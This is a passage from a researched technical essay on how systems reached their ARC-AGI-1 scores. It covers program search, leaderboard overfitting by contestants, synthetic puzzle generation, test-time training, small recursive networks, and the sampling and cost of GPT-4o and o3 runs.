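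The first pair rules out "trim, mirror". If the puzzle had only the second pair, both programs would fit, because a single cell looks the same in a mirror. They are also equally long, so there would be no simpler one to choose. Icecuber could submit both answers, since the contest allowed three guesses.

### Did search solve half of the hidden puzzles?

The best entry of 2020 solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, but the entries did not all solve the same ones. In their paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report a later analysis which found that all of that year's submissions together solved 49% of the puzzles. Most of the successful submissions reportedly used some form of brute-force program search, so Chollet and colleagues infer that exhaustive search might solve nearly half of the puzzles without the efficient abstract reasoning that the test is supposed to measure.

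The 49% figure counts every puzzle that at least one team solved, and no single system scored that high. If one team solves puzzles 1 to 20 and another solves puzzles 11 to 30, together they have solved 30, although each scored only 20. To earn the combined score, a single program would have to run both methods within the time limit and choose which answers to submit without knowing which were right.

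An actual combination of the two best programs gives a better idea of what was achievable. They scored 21% and 19% separately, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reports that an ensemble of the two scored about 31%, which was still the highest score on the hidden puzzles in April 2023. The two programs can have solved at most about nine of the same puzzles, so their strengths were quite different, but the ensemble still fell well short of 49%.

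Luck can also inflate a total pooled from so many entries. If each of 914 independent entries had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right grid for a puzzle by a method that made no real sense, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 60%. The real entries were far from independent, because contestants shared ideas and code, and one in a thousand may be too high for an exact grid. But a puzzle that only one team solved is still weaker evidence than one that fifty teams solved, and Chollet and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two cases.

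Still, their inference is about the puzzles, so it makes sense to pool the entries. If one program finds a puzzle's rule by search, then search can solve that puzzle, even if the same program fails on others. The share of puzzles that search can solve may even be above 49%, since the programs could have searched further with more time. The demonstration pairs also make it easier to choose among the answers, because they rule out most of the wrong programs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee later adapted DreamCoder, a system that writes programs with some guidance from a neural network, to ARC. It found programs that fitted the demonstrations of 98 public puzzles, and it got the test right on 88 of them.

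"Brute force" is a misleading description of what solved the puzzles, because the search also relied on human ideas that a faster computer would not have supplied. DreamCoder tried 3.1 billion programs on the 800 public puzzles, or nearly four million per puzzle, which is a similar order of magnitude to icecuber's limit of ten million pieces. Yet DreamCoder solved only 88 puzzles, while icecuber solved 369. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that DreamCoder could catch up by adopting icecuber's colour handling and its greedy stacker, both of which Wind came up with specifically for ARC.

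By Chollet's definition, this help counts against a system's intelligence. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) makes this point about icecuber's many primitives. Wind wrote after the contest, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The 49% is therefore best read as the share of puzzles that someone's prepared set of operations could solve, usually with search.

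### One or two steps from a familiar list

Hand-written operations worked because the puzzles required few steps. Chollet and colleagues write that a solver could handle most of ARC-AGI-1 by finding a single high-level transformation, such as "objects fall down". A program that already has a function for falling objects can solve such a puzzle in one step.

The number of steps a puzzle needs depends on the language as well as the puzzle. DreamCoder's language had no function for outlining an object. To solve a puzzle that required an outline, DreamCoder drew a border around the object, drew another around the result, and kept the cells that the second border shared with the original picture. An outline function would have done this in one step. A limit of four steps is therefore quite generous for a language whose author has already combined common sequences of steps into single functions.

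The list of functions did not have to be very long either. The second-placed program had only 50 operations, compared with icecuber's 142, and scored two points less. It searched for chains of operations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. Larchenko reports in *abstract_reasoning* that one member's part of the third-placed team's entry solved 138 of the training puzzles and 96 of the evaluation puzzles.

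*Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* describes how the leading contestants, working separately, built languages with much the same operations. These operations cut out parts of the grid by colour, shape or position, recoloured them, checked for symmetry, and moved or copied objects. Some of this overlap comes from Chollet's published list of core knowledge, which everyone had read. But core knowledge allows many other operations, so the overlap is also a sign that the public puzzles kept using the same ones.

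Michael Hodel's ARC-DSL provides more systematic evidence. Hodel published a language of 160 functions, along with a hand-written program for each of the 400 training puzzles. The programs needed fewer functions than there were puzzles, so not every puzzle needed an operation of its own. According to mdda, who adapted the work for language models in *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, the aim was to have few primitives, each useful for many puzzles. Hodel also won ARCathon, the 2022 ARC contest, with what *MADIL* (2025) describes as brute-force search.

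However, the 400 programs are weaker evidence than they look. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* explains that some of ARC-DSL's functions combine other functions or choose between them, much as in an ordinary programming language, and don't change a grid themselves. A language with such functions can express very complicated rules if the programs are long enough, so a program's existence does not mean that a search could find it. Hodel could also see the puzzles and their answers when writing the programs.

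The 400 evaluation puzzles are a fairer test, because ARC-DSL came with no programs for them. *Synthesizing symbolic models* searched for programs by computer and could use only the puzzles for which it found at least one. A failure may mean that the language lacked a necessary operation or that the search stopped too early.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured recurrence more directly while building another language. The researchers had first designed two languages by hand, but neither could express enough of the training puzzles. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, name the one to three most important concepts in each of 1,000 training puzzles, and indexed the puzzles by concept. Over six rounds, they wrote functions for the most common concepts that the language still lacked, excluding any that appeared in fewer than three puzzles. Nearly half of the final language's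 91 functions deal with objects and the relations between them, and the rest handle individual cells and the rectangles around objects. The exercise confirms that many concepts recur, although the model's labels may make the puzzles seem more alike than they are.

Some rules do not recur. One puzzle requires orange squares above, below and on either side of every blue object, and yellow squares at the corners of every red one. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* treats these as one-off steps that do not belong in a language for ARC. A developer could add them, but each would probably help with only one puzzle, and after enough additions a general programming language would be the better choice. Such puzzles help explain why the prepared lists fell far short of solving all the hidden puzzles.

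Even a familiar type of transformation can appear in a form that icecuber's functions do not cover. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* tested icecuber on 160 new and deliberately easy puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts that occur in ARC. Icecuber averaged about 51%, compared with about 91% for people. It solved 77% of the test grids for extending a line to a boundary but only 23% for copying, while people scored at least 83% on every concept. Icecuber could copy only in the ways that chains of its functions allowed, whereas a person who understands copying can usually apply it to new arrangements of objects.

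### What 10,000 scores gave away

Contestants could look for recurring types among the public puzzles, and the leaderboard also let them learn about the hidden ones. Kaggle contests normally base the running score on one part of the hidden data and the final ranking on another, so that contestants can't win by fitting a program to the first part. The 2020 contest used the same 100 hidden puzzles for both.

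Suppose a program solves 18 of 100 hidden puzzles. When its developer adds a function that makes objects fall and resubmits the program, the score rises to 20. At least two of the hidden puzzles probably involve something falling, so the developer keeps the function. The developer then adds a function for drawing spirals, but the score does not change. Because running time is limited, the developer removes it. After many such rounds, the program contains operations that suit these 100 puzzles and has lost others that might have suited a different set.

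*Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* points out that this happens even to contestants who are not trying to probe the puzzles, since people naturally remove code that does not seem to help. Others guessed deliberately. *Formal Fields* (2020), by another entrant, says that the winner spent time guessing what ideas the unseen puzzles might contain and adding them to the language.

A contestant could also design a submission purely to gain information. For example, a contestant could take a program that normally solves 20 hidden puzzles and make it leave its answer blank whenever the test grid has more than 20 rows. If the score dropped to 15, the contestant would know that five of those puzzles have grids that large. Contestants could learn only a little from each score, but they saw an estimated 10,000 scores over the four contests, held in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Published code could carry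 the lessons from one contest into the next. ARC Prize notes in its guide that one approach to the benchmark was to piece together existing public solutions. A contestant who did so also inherited any tuning in them.

Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk, but they do not measure how much it raised anyone's score. A rough check is possible because they also ran icecuber on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which the organisers introduced in 2024, so Wind could not have tuned it to them. It scored 17%, compared with 20.6% on the private puzzles. With only 100 puzzles in each set, a gap that size could easily be chance. Leaderboard tuning may have added a few points to icecuber's score, but most of its ability carried over to the new puzzles.

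Wind's familiarity with some of the puzzles seems to have made a bigger difference. Icecuber solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 40%, about twice its private score. Wind had worked through 100 of those puzzles by hand. If icecuber solved all 100, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20%. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, since Chollet and colleagues describe the public evaluation puzzles as generally easier than the private ones. On ARC-AGI-2, whose designers set out to resist this kind of search, icecuber scored 1.6%.

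## 2023 to 2025: training on the transformations that puzzles tend to use

People had to notice which transformations recurred and write functions for them in the search programs of 2020. A neural network can learn the same regularities from enough examples. General-purpose language models did poorly on the puzzles. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 9% on the public evaluation puzzles and 5% on the semi-private ones (ARC Prize, 2024).

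Developers therefore generated training examples and trained their models further on each new puzzle before the models answered it. The best score on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition.

### More examples of known rules

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) introduced RE-ARC, a collection of generators for the 400 training puzzles. Each generator is a short program that produces random examples of one puzzle's rule. For a puzzle about falling objects, it might choose the grid size and the number, shapes, colours and positions of the objects, then draw the input and output. Hodel also removed accidental limits, so if a puzzle's original grids were all the same size but its rule did not require this, the generator varied the size.

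Each generator has a verifier, a program that works out the output from the input, so examples for which the two programs give different outputs can be thrown away. Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, and a typical one makes about 1,000 verified examples a second.

RE-ARC contains no new rules. Hodel considered solving a different but related puzzle much more relevant to ARC than solving new examples of a familiar one. Training on RE-ARC gives a network many examples of objects falling and shapes filling with colour, but these help with a hidden puzzle only if it uses similar operations.

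### New puzzles from old ones

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, had language models invent new rules as well. Their system, BARC, makes puzzles in four steps:

1. People write a "seed" for each of 100 training puzzles (later 160). It contains a description of the puzzle, a Python function that applies the rule, and another that generates suitable inputs.
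2. A language model reads some of the descriptions and writes a new one that changes or combines their ideas.
3. A language model writes the two functions for the new description, using the most similar seeds as examples.
4. The computer runs the functions to produce pairs of grids.

For instance, the language model might combine a seed about falling objects with another about the largest object to write a puzzle in which only the largest object falls. The biggest collection had 400,000 puzzles, some of them from RE-ARC.

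Li and colleagues used such puzzles to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. One copy learned induction, writing a program that fits the demonstrations and running it on the test input. The other learned transduction, predicting the output grid directly. After training on the largest collection of puzzles, induction solved 38% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 20,000 sampled programs per puzzle, and transduction solved 29%. Extra training on each puzzle and a better way of ranking answers raised transduction to 43%. The full system used induction when it found a program that fit the demonstrations and transduction otherwise, and scored 56.75%.

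Making more puzzles from the same seeds kept raising the score, but adding seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that after enough seeds the model has seen essentially all the important ones. If so, about a hundred puzzles were enough to cover most of the concepts in the other public puzzles.

The full system needed more compute than Kaggle allowed, so the team entered a smaller version without the extra training on each puzzle. This version scored 19% on Kaggle's private puzzles, compared with 36.5% on the public evaluation puzzles.

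### Turning and recolouring

Developers can also create more puzzles without writing new rules by rotating, reflecting and recolouring existing ones, which researchers call augmentation. A puzzle has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), and the ten colours can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, which gives about 29 million versions. If black remains the background, as it usually is, there are still about 2.9 million.

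The developer has to make the same change to every grid in the puzzle so that a single rule still explains all the pairs, though it may not be the original rule. If a puzzle about falling objects is turned by 90 degrees, for example, the objects move sideways instead. Augmentation therefore teaches the network a regularity that people had already noticed, which is that ARC rules seldom depend on one particular direction or colour. Icecuber's flipped copies relied on the same regularity.

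### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own demonstration pairs before the model answers. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, credit Jack Cole of the team MindsAI with first suggesting it for ARC. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, studied it in detail. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, their method works like this:

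1. Treat one pair as if it were the test and the other two as its demonstrations. Doing this with each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles.
2. Shuffle, rotate and recolour these to make up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on the practice puzzles, and leave the main model unchanged.
4. Answer several altered versions of the real puzzle, undo the alterations, and submit the two grids that get the most votes.
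5. Discard the adapter and start again with the next puzzle.

The model trains on the demonstration pairs, whereas a search program uses them to check its guesses. This training does not use the hidden output the model must predict.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on 80 public evaluation puzzles, using a model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights). Test-time training increased the number of solved puzzles about sixfold. Compared with the full method, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the altered copies, 38% fewer when it trained on single pairs instead of practice puzzles, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. Adding test-time training and voting raised the score of a model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 puzzles.

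Test-time training also helped transduction solve more of the puzzles that program search could solve. Of the puzzles that BARC's programs solved, its transduction model solved 42.2% before the training and 73.5% with Akyürek and colleagues' version of it. A combination of both groups' systems scored about 62% on the public evaluation puzzles but 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles may differ more from the training data.

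### The ARChitects' entry of 2024

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, combined all these methods. *The LLM ARChitect*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, describes how the team adapted Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Language models divide text into units called tokens, and some tokens stand for several digits, which is unhelpful when each digit is a cell in a grid. The team cut the model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64 and gave each cell its own token.

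The first round of training took place before the contest run. The version that scored 53.5% on the private puzzles trained on about 294,000 examples from RE-ARC, 51,000 altered copies of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and 23,000 altered copies of puzzles from ConceptARC. A later version that also used 200,000 of BARC's puzzles scored 56.5%, but it finished after the deadline. A difference that small could also be due to chance.

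The second round was test-time training on Kaggle's computers, using the demonstration pairs of the hidden puzzles. It took an estimated five hours and twenty minutes of the twelve hours allowed. To save time, the team split the hidden puzzles in half and trained one copy of the model on each half, instead of training separately for each puzzle.

The model then produced possible answers by writing a grid cell by cell, giving a probability for every colour the next cell could have. The usual methods are to take the most likely colour each time, which gives only one answer, or to pick a colour at random in proportion to its probability, which may keep returning the same answer. The ARChitects instead explored every sequence of colours whose combined probability stayed above a cutoff.

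Suppose the cutoff is 10% and the model is unsure about only two cells. For the first, it gives red 70%, blue 25% and green 5%, so the program drops green immediately. If the first cell is red, the second has an 80% chance of being red and a 20% chance of being blue. Multiplying gives 56% and 14%, so both grids survive. If the first cell is blue, the options for the second are 70% and 30%, which give 17.5% and 7.5%, so only the 17.5% grid survives. The program ends up with three candidate grids. It can safely abandon a path as soon as its probability falls below the cutoff, because further multiplication can't raise it.

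The team ran this search on 8 to 16 altered versions of each puzzle, because some answers are easier for the model in another orientation. The model reads a grid row by row, so horizontal neighbours are next to each other in the text, while vertical neighbours are far apart. An error in a vertical line may become obvious only when the grid is turned.

### How the entry chose two answers

The ARChitects used the same idea to choose which candidates to submit. They altered each candidate along with its puzzle, calculated the model's probability for it in each version, and multiplied the probabilities. The table uses invented numbers for two candidates and four versions.

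| Candidate | Original | Rotated | Reflected | Recoloured | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.0030 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.0147 |

Candidate A has a higher probability than B in three of the four versions, and a higher sum. But its probability in the reflected version is so low that B has the higher product. Multiplication suits the task because a correct grid should be plausible in every version, so a very low probability in even one is evidence against a candidate.

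Franzen and colleagues tested this on 100 public evaluation puzzles that they had kept out of training. The candidates included the right answer for 80 of them. Choosing by the original probabilities scored 60.5, adding the eight probabilities scored 65, and multiplying them scored 72.5. The team cautions that the model had trained on the other 300 evaluation puzzles, which may have shared concepts with these 100 and raised the scores a little.

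Their 2025 follow-up avoids that problem. The first round of training used only RE-ARC, and the team measured the score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles as they added each stage:

| Stage added | Score |
|---|---|
| First round of training, on RE-ARC | 18.3% |
| Test-time training | 44.5% |
| One candidate from each of 16 altered versions | 62.5% |
| Choice by product of probabilities | 67.6% |
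| Search for all candidates above a cutoff | 71.6% |

A network trained only on the 400 known rules solved fewer than one in five of the new puzzles. It gained most of its final score when it also trained on the new puzzles and processed several transformed versions of each. But the table doesn't show how much the first round of training contributed in total, because every later stage built on it.

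MindsAI scored 55.5% in 2024, higher than the ARChitects, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. Cole and Mohamed Osman later defended this line of work in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). They write that language models without additional training have some ability to recognise patterns but struggle with the abstraction that ARC requires.

### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

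In June 2025, Sapient, a research laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had only 27 million parameters and reportedly solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles. Its developers attributed this result to a brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details. The model also feeds its answer back into itself several times to refine it.

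ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published that August, reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles. It also describes experiments that changed one factor at a time. The brain-inspired design made little difference, as an ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with the same number of parameters came within about five points of HRM.

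Refinement mattered much more. One round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but answering in one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Augmentation was also essential, but 300 altered versions of each puzzle did almost as well as the 1,000 Sapient had used, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

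The experiment most relevant to learned regularities changed HRM's training data. HRM had trained on the 400 training puzzles, 160 puzzles from ConceptARC, and the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles on which it would later be tested. When ARC Prize removed the first two groups, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore kept about three quarters of its score when it trained only on the demonstration pairs from the test puzzles.

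HRM still learned from 400 puzzles at once in this experiment, so regularities that the evaluation puzzles share could have helped it. ARC Prize did not have time to train the model on one puzzle at a time, but guessed that it would then score about 21%, the same as a system that already worked that way.

### Networks that start from nothing

That system was CompressARC, by Liao and Gu. It trains a new network for each puzzle, starting from random weights and using only that puzzle. Each network has 76,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the ARChitects' model. The network is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has to capture the rule the pairs share. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

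CompressARC can't have learned which transformations recur, because it is trained only on the puzzle it is solving. But its designers did give it some prior information about the format by building some of the grids' symmetries into the network. It also scored only half as high as icecuber, which uses hand-written functions, on the same 400 puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler successor to HRM, has seven million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues group it with methods that need no pretraining. This is true in that it does not start from an existing language model, but it does train on the public training puzzles and on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on.

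*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a published copy of TRM. The model scored 40% when its answer was chosen by a vote across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and 29.25% when it answered once. It reached nearly all of its accuracy after the first of its repeated steps. When the researchers gave it the wrong identification number for each puzzle, it solved none. TRM, like HRM, receives only the test input and this number, so any information it has about the rule comes from earlier training on that puzzle's pairs. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the number may work like a key that retrieves a stored program, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this.

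In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) compared TRM with VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats each puzzle as a problem of turning one image into another. They trained both models separately on each evaluation puzzle, much as ARC Prize had wanted to do with HRM, starting either from random weights or after practice on the 400 training puzzles. The table compares the two models' best results with those of the other systems, all on the public evaluation puzzles.

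| System | Puzzles in training besides the one to be solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 20% |
| TRM | None | 19.6% |
| VARC | None | 35.5% |
| HRM | Demonstrations of the other evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| TRM | 400 training puzzles | 37.5% |
| VARC | 400 training puzzles | 40.0% |
| HRM | Training puzzles, ConceptARC and evaluation demonstrations | 41% |
| ARChitects, 2025 | RE-ARC, after general language training | 71.6% |

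Training on other puzzles almost doubled TRM's score but added only 4.5 points to VARC's. So a network can solve about a third of these puzzles without training on other ARC puzzles. How much it gains from that training depends heavily on its design. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance, but an 18-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise.

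Starting from random weights also needs a lot of computation. More training on each puzzle improved both models in every comparison, but the longer runs took roughly 150 to 200 hours on a graphics processor for all 400 puzzles, versus 10 to 18 for the shorter ones. But Mithil Vakde's small transformer, another system with little prior data, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents.

Scores above about 45% generally came from systems with more preparation. VARC's developers reported 54.5% after also training it on RE-ARC, and the ARChitects' 71.6% came from a model trained on RE-ARC and general language data, with several hundred times as many parameters. Because these systems differ in more than one way, comparing them does not isolate the value of learned regularities. Even the networks with no prior training rely on their designers' knowledge of ARC, because the designers chose the alterations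 that leave a puzzle solvable.

### Preparing for the test or learning the basics

Chollet's objection to gaining skill through training data seems to apply here. Chollet and colleagues say ARC's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its puzzles in advance, and training on 400,000 imitations is a form of preparation. Franzen and colleagues had a similar worry in 2025, so they trained on neither BARC's puzzles nor ConceptARC. They wanted to avoid "conceptual leakage", in which a training set contains the same type of problem as the test and so may make the test easier than its designers intended. Developers still trained on synthetic puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on them, and some commercial models used ARC's colour code without being given it.

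The other interpretation is that the networks were learning what ARC solvers are expected to know already. People who attempt the puzzles have years of experience with objects, symmetry and falling things, which a network with random weights lacks. Chollet and colleagues say they designed the public training puzzles to expose solvers to all the core knowledge they need. On this interpretation, RE-ARC simply gives networks more practice with material that solvers are meant to learn from.

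Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles is cheating. They answer that their real training data are the 160 seeds, which the computer expands into practice material before the test. By this count, BARC learns from few examples, although it uses a lot of computation. But the count leaves out the help people gave by explaining the seeds in words, writing a library of useful functions, and choosing the last 60 puzzles because earlier models had struggled with them. It also leaves out the vast amounts of text and code used to train the language models that wrote the new puzzles.

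Results on other puzzles give the second reading some support. The ARChitects' 2025 system scored 73.3% on ConceptARC without training on it in the first round. Icecuber scored 51%, even with three attempts per test instead of two, and people scored well above both. The trained network could evidently apply these concepts more flexibly than a fixed list of functions.

Li and colleagues divided the public evaluation puzzles into five groups by how many people solved them. Their models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. The models seem to have learned what short Python programs do to grids, which only partly overlaps with what people find obvious. If training had given them the same basic concepts that people have, they should have had the least trouble with the easiest puzzles.

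## 2024: raising ARC-AGI-1 scores with test-time compute

Test-time training uses extra computation on each puzzle to change the model. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and have it generate thousands of answers to the same puzzle. Both are forms of test-time compute, which is computation used while answering rather than during earlier training.

Two systems in 2024 made many attempts at each puzzle. Ryan Greenblatt's system had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 model produced up to 1,024 long chains of reasoning. The o3 preview scored 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o had scored 5% with a single direct answer.

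### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. If each program has probability p of being correct, then n independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, a single sample will almost certainly fail, but 8,000 samples will include at least one correct program about 99.97% of the time.

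| Chance that one program is right | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 8,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

The formula holds only if the samples are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads the shapes in a grid once, it will probably misread them in most samples, so p for that puzzle may be close to zero. The average p across puzzles doesn't show this. If p is 0.002 for half the puzzles and zero for the rest, the average is 0.001, but 8,000 samples per puzzle will solve only half of them.

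The solver also needs a reliable checker, but ARC's demonstration pairs are imperfect because a wrong program sometimes fits them all. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is right, and two in 1,000 are wrong but fit the pairs. After 8,000 samples, the solver has about eight right programs and 16 wrong ones that passed the check, and more sampling produces more of both. If the wrong programs all give the same answer, that answer will win a vote, although the solver may still submit the right answer as a second guess.

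### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per puzzle

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built the system in about six days in June 2024, at a cost of around $40,000. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes how it handles a puzzle:

1. Show GPT-4o the grids as images and as text. The text gives each cell a coordinate, as in a spreadsheet, and lists the cells in each connected shape. If the input and output are the same size, some prompts also list the cells that change colour.
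2. Add hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. There is one set for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for puzzles in which it does not.
3. Ask GPT-4o to work out the rule and write a Python program for it, about 5,000 times.
4. Run the programs on the demonstration inputs. If fewer than 32 of them fit every pair, pick 12 that come close.
5. Show GPT-4o what each of the 12 got wrong and ask for corrections, about 3,000 in total. The most promising program gets 384 attempts, the next gets 288, and so on.
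6. Let the programs that fit all the pairs vote on the test output, and submit the three most popular grids.

The text versions of the grids were necessary because GPT-4o saw the images poorly. It could not reliably read the colours in grids larger than 12 by 12. Greenblatt measured how much the prompts, the extra samples and the revision step contributed, using 100 of the public evaluation puzzles:

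| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, then revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt, each doubling of the number of samples added about three percentage points to the score. The formula gives this pattern if puzzles vary very widely in difficulty. A doubling mainly helps with puzzles that fall between those the system already solves and those it still has almost no chance of solving. If there are about as many puzzles with p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, each doubling adds about the same number of solutions.

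The number of samples needed therefore rises steeply with the target score. Greenblatt estimated that the best prompt without revision would need 100,000 samples to reach 50%, and that the simplest prompt would need 1.5 million. Revision was a much better use of computation than more first drafts, because it fixed about a fifth of the puzzles the system was still getting wrong. Even with revision, reaching 70% would take around two million samples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ARC Prize 2024* that reaching 85% would take roughly 100 million programs per puzzle.

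The system scored 72% on 100 of the easier training puzzles, where people averaged 85%. With two guesses instead of three, it scored 70% on the training puzzles and 48% on the evaluation puzzles. Greenblatt used "SoTA" (state of the art) in the post's title because the previous record was 34%. But that record was on the private puzzles, and readers pointed out that the same earlier system had scored about 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt agreed that the claim would not have been justified if this had been known.

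ARC Prize later verified a score of 43% on the semi-private puzzles and 42% on the public evaluation puzzles. The public puzzles and their answers are on GitHub, so they were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Because the two scores are so close, memorised answers can't explain much of the result.

The system used some regularities in the puzzles. For example, it rejected any answer identical to the test input, because ARC has no puzzle with such an answer. Greenblatt considered writing specialised prompts for many more categories of puzzle. This would probably have raised the score, but he thought it would somewhat defeat the purpose of the test.

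Brute-force search was still competitive. In the 2024 Kaggle contest, Agnis Liukis used it with a domain-specific language to score 40% on the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that programs written by language models did not decisively beat brute-force search "with comparable compute budgets". That conclusion may be too favorable to the language models, because Kaggle entries could use only about $10 of computing, while the public leaderboard on which Greenblatt competed allowed up to $10,000. GPT-4o had the advantage of writing ordinary Python, so nobody had to design a language for the puzzles first.

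### OpenAI's o3 preview

OpenAI's o-series models do much of the extra computation within a single answer, by writing a long chain of thought before they respond. In it, they can try an idea, notice a mistake and start again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, released that September, scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, o1-preview took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

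The much larger jump came in December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of o3 at two settings:

| Puzzles | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public evaluation | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Each sample used about 56,000 tokens on the semi-private puzzles, so the higher setting used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. Even at that setting, the model failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people.

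Increasing o3's samples from six to 1,024, more than seven doublings, added only about 12 points on the semi-private puzzles, though a score already above 75% has less room to improve. Most of o3's advantage over earlier models was therefore already present at six samples. It may still have searched a lot within each sample, because a chain of thought of 56,000 tokens has room for many abandoned attempts.

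OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the 400 public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for solvers to learn from, so this was within the rules. But ARC Prize could not test a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had raised the score.

The o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports semi-private scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. According to OpenAI, this was a different model, with less test-time compute and further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, although its training data may have included the public puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, the lower scores do not show how much the compute or the ARC training had contributed to the earlier results.

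At the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The 82% probably overstates the model's ability, since the puzzles it failed to answer tended to be ones that models using less compute had trouble with. The model tended to use more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. On puzzles it solved at both the medium and high settings, it used more tokens at high to reach the same answer.

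### Three prices for the same test

Estimates of the o3 preview's cost per puzzle differ by a factor of ten. OpenAI did not disclose its computing costs, and it never sold this version, so there was no list price. ARC Prize instead multiplied the number of tokens the model had used by the price of another OpenAI model. It later changed which model's price it used, and then changed it again.

Pfister and Jud used the original figures, $20 per puzzle with six samples and $3,460 with 1,024. In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its estimates on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noted that this raised the lower figure from $20 to $200, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the new higher figure. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro.

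| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
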